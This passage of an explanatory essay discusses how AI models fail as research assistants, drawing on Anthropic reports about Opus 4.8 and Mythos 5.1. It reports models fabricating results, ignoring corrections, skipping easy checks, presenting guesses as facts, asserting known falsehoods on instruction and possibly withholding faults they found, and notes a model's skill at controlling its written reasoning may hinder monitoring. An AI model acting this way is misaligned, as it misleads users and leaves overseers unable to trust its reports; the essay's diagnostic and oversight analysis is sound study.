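The same document describes five cases in which Opus 4.8 fell short of a human researcher. Anthropic labels two as fabrication and three as ignoring a correction, and in two the model skipped an easy check. The model might have found the fault if it had looked, so skipping a check is different from being unable to find the fault or concealing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the document, remarks that most of these failures look like lying, laziness or cutting corners. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a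 blog post about Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos 5, similarly describes the model skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic chose the five Opus cases as examples, so they don't show how common each problem is.

Honesty doesn't always improve as models become more capable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. Better error detection would not prevent such assertions, because the model already knew they were false.

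The remedy depends on why a fault goes uncorrected. If the model can't find the fault, a second model or an outside test can help. If it skips checks, the software around it can require them and record whether they ran. If it finds faults but doesn't report them, more checking won't help unless someone else sees the findings.

One way to tell these cases apart is to give the work back to the same model in a fresh session and ask it to find faults. If it again finds none, inability is the more likely explanation. If it does find the fault, it may have withheld it the first time, or it may have the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured. If the fault appears in the original reasoning but not in the report, the model had found it. A fault missing from both is harder to classify. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes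 in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
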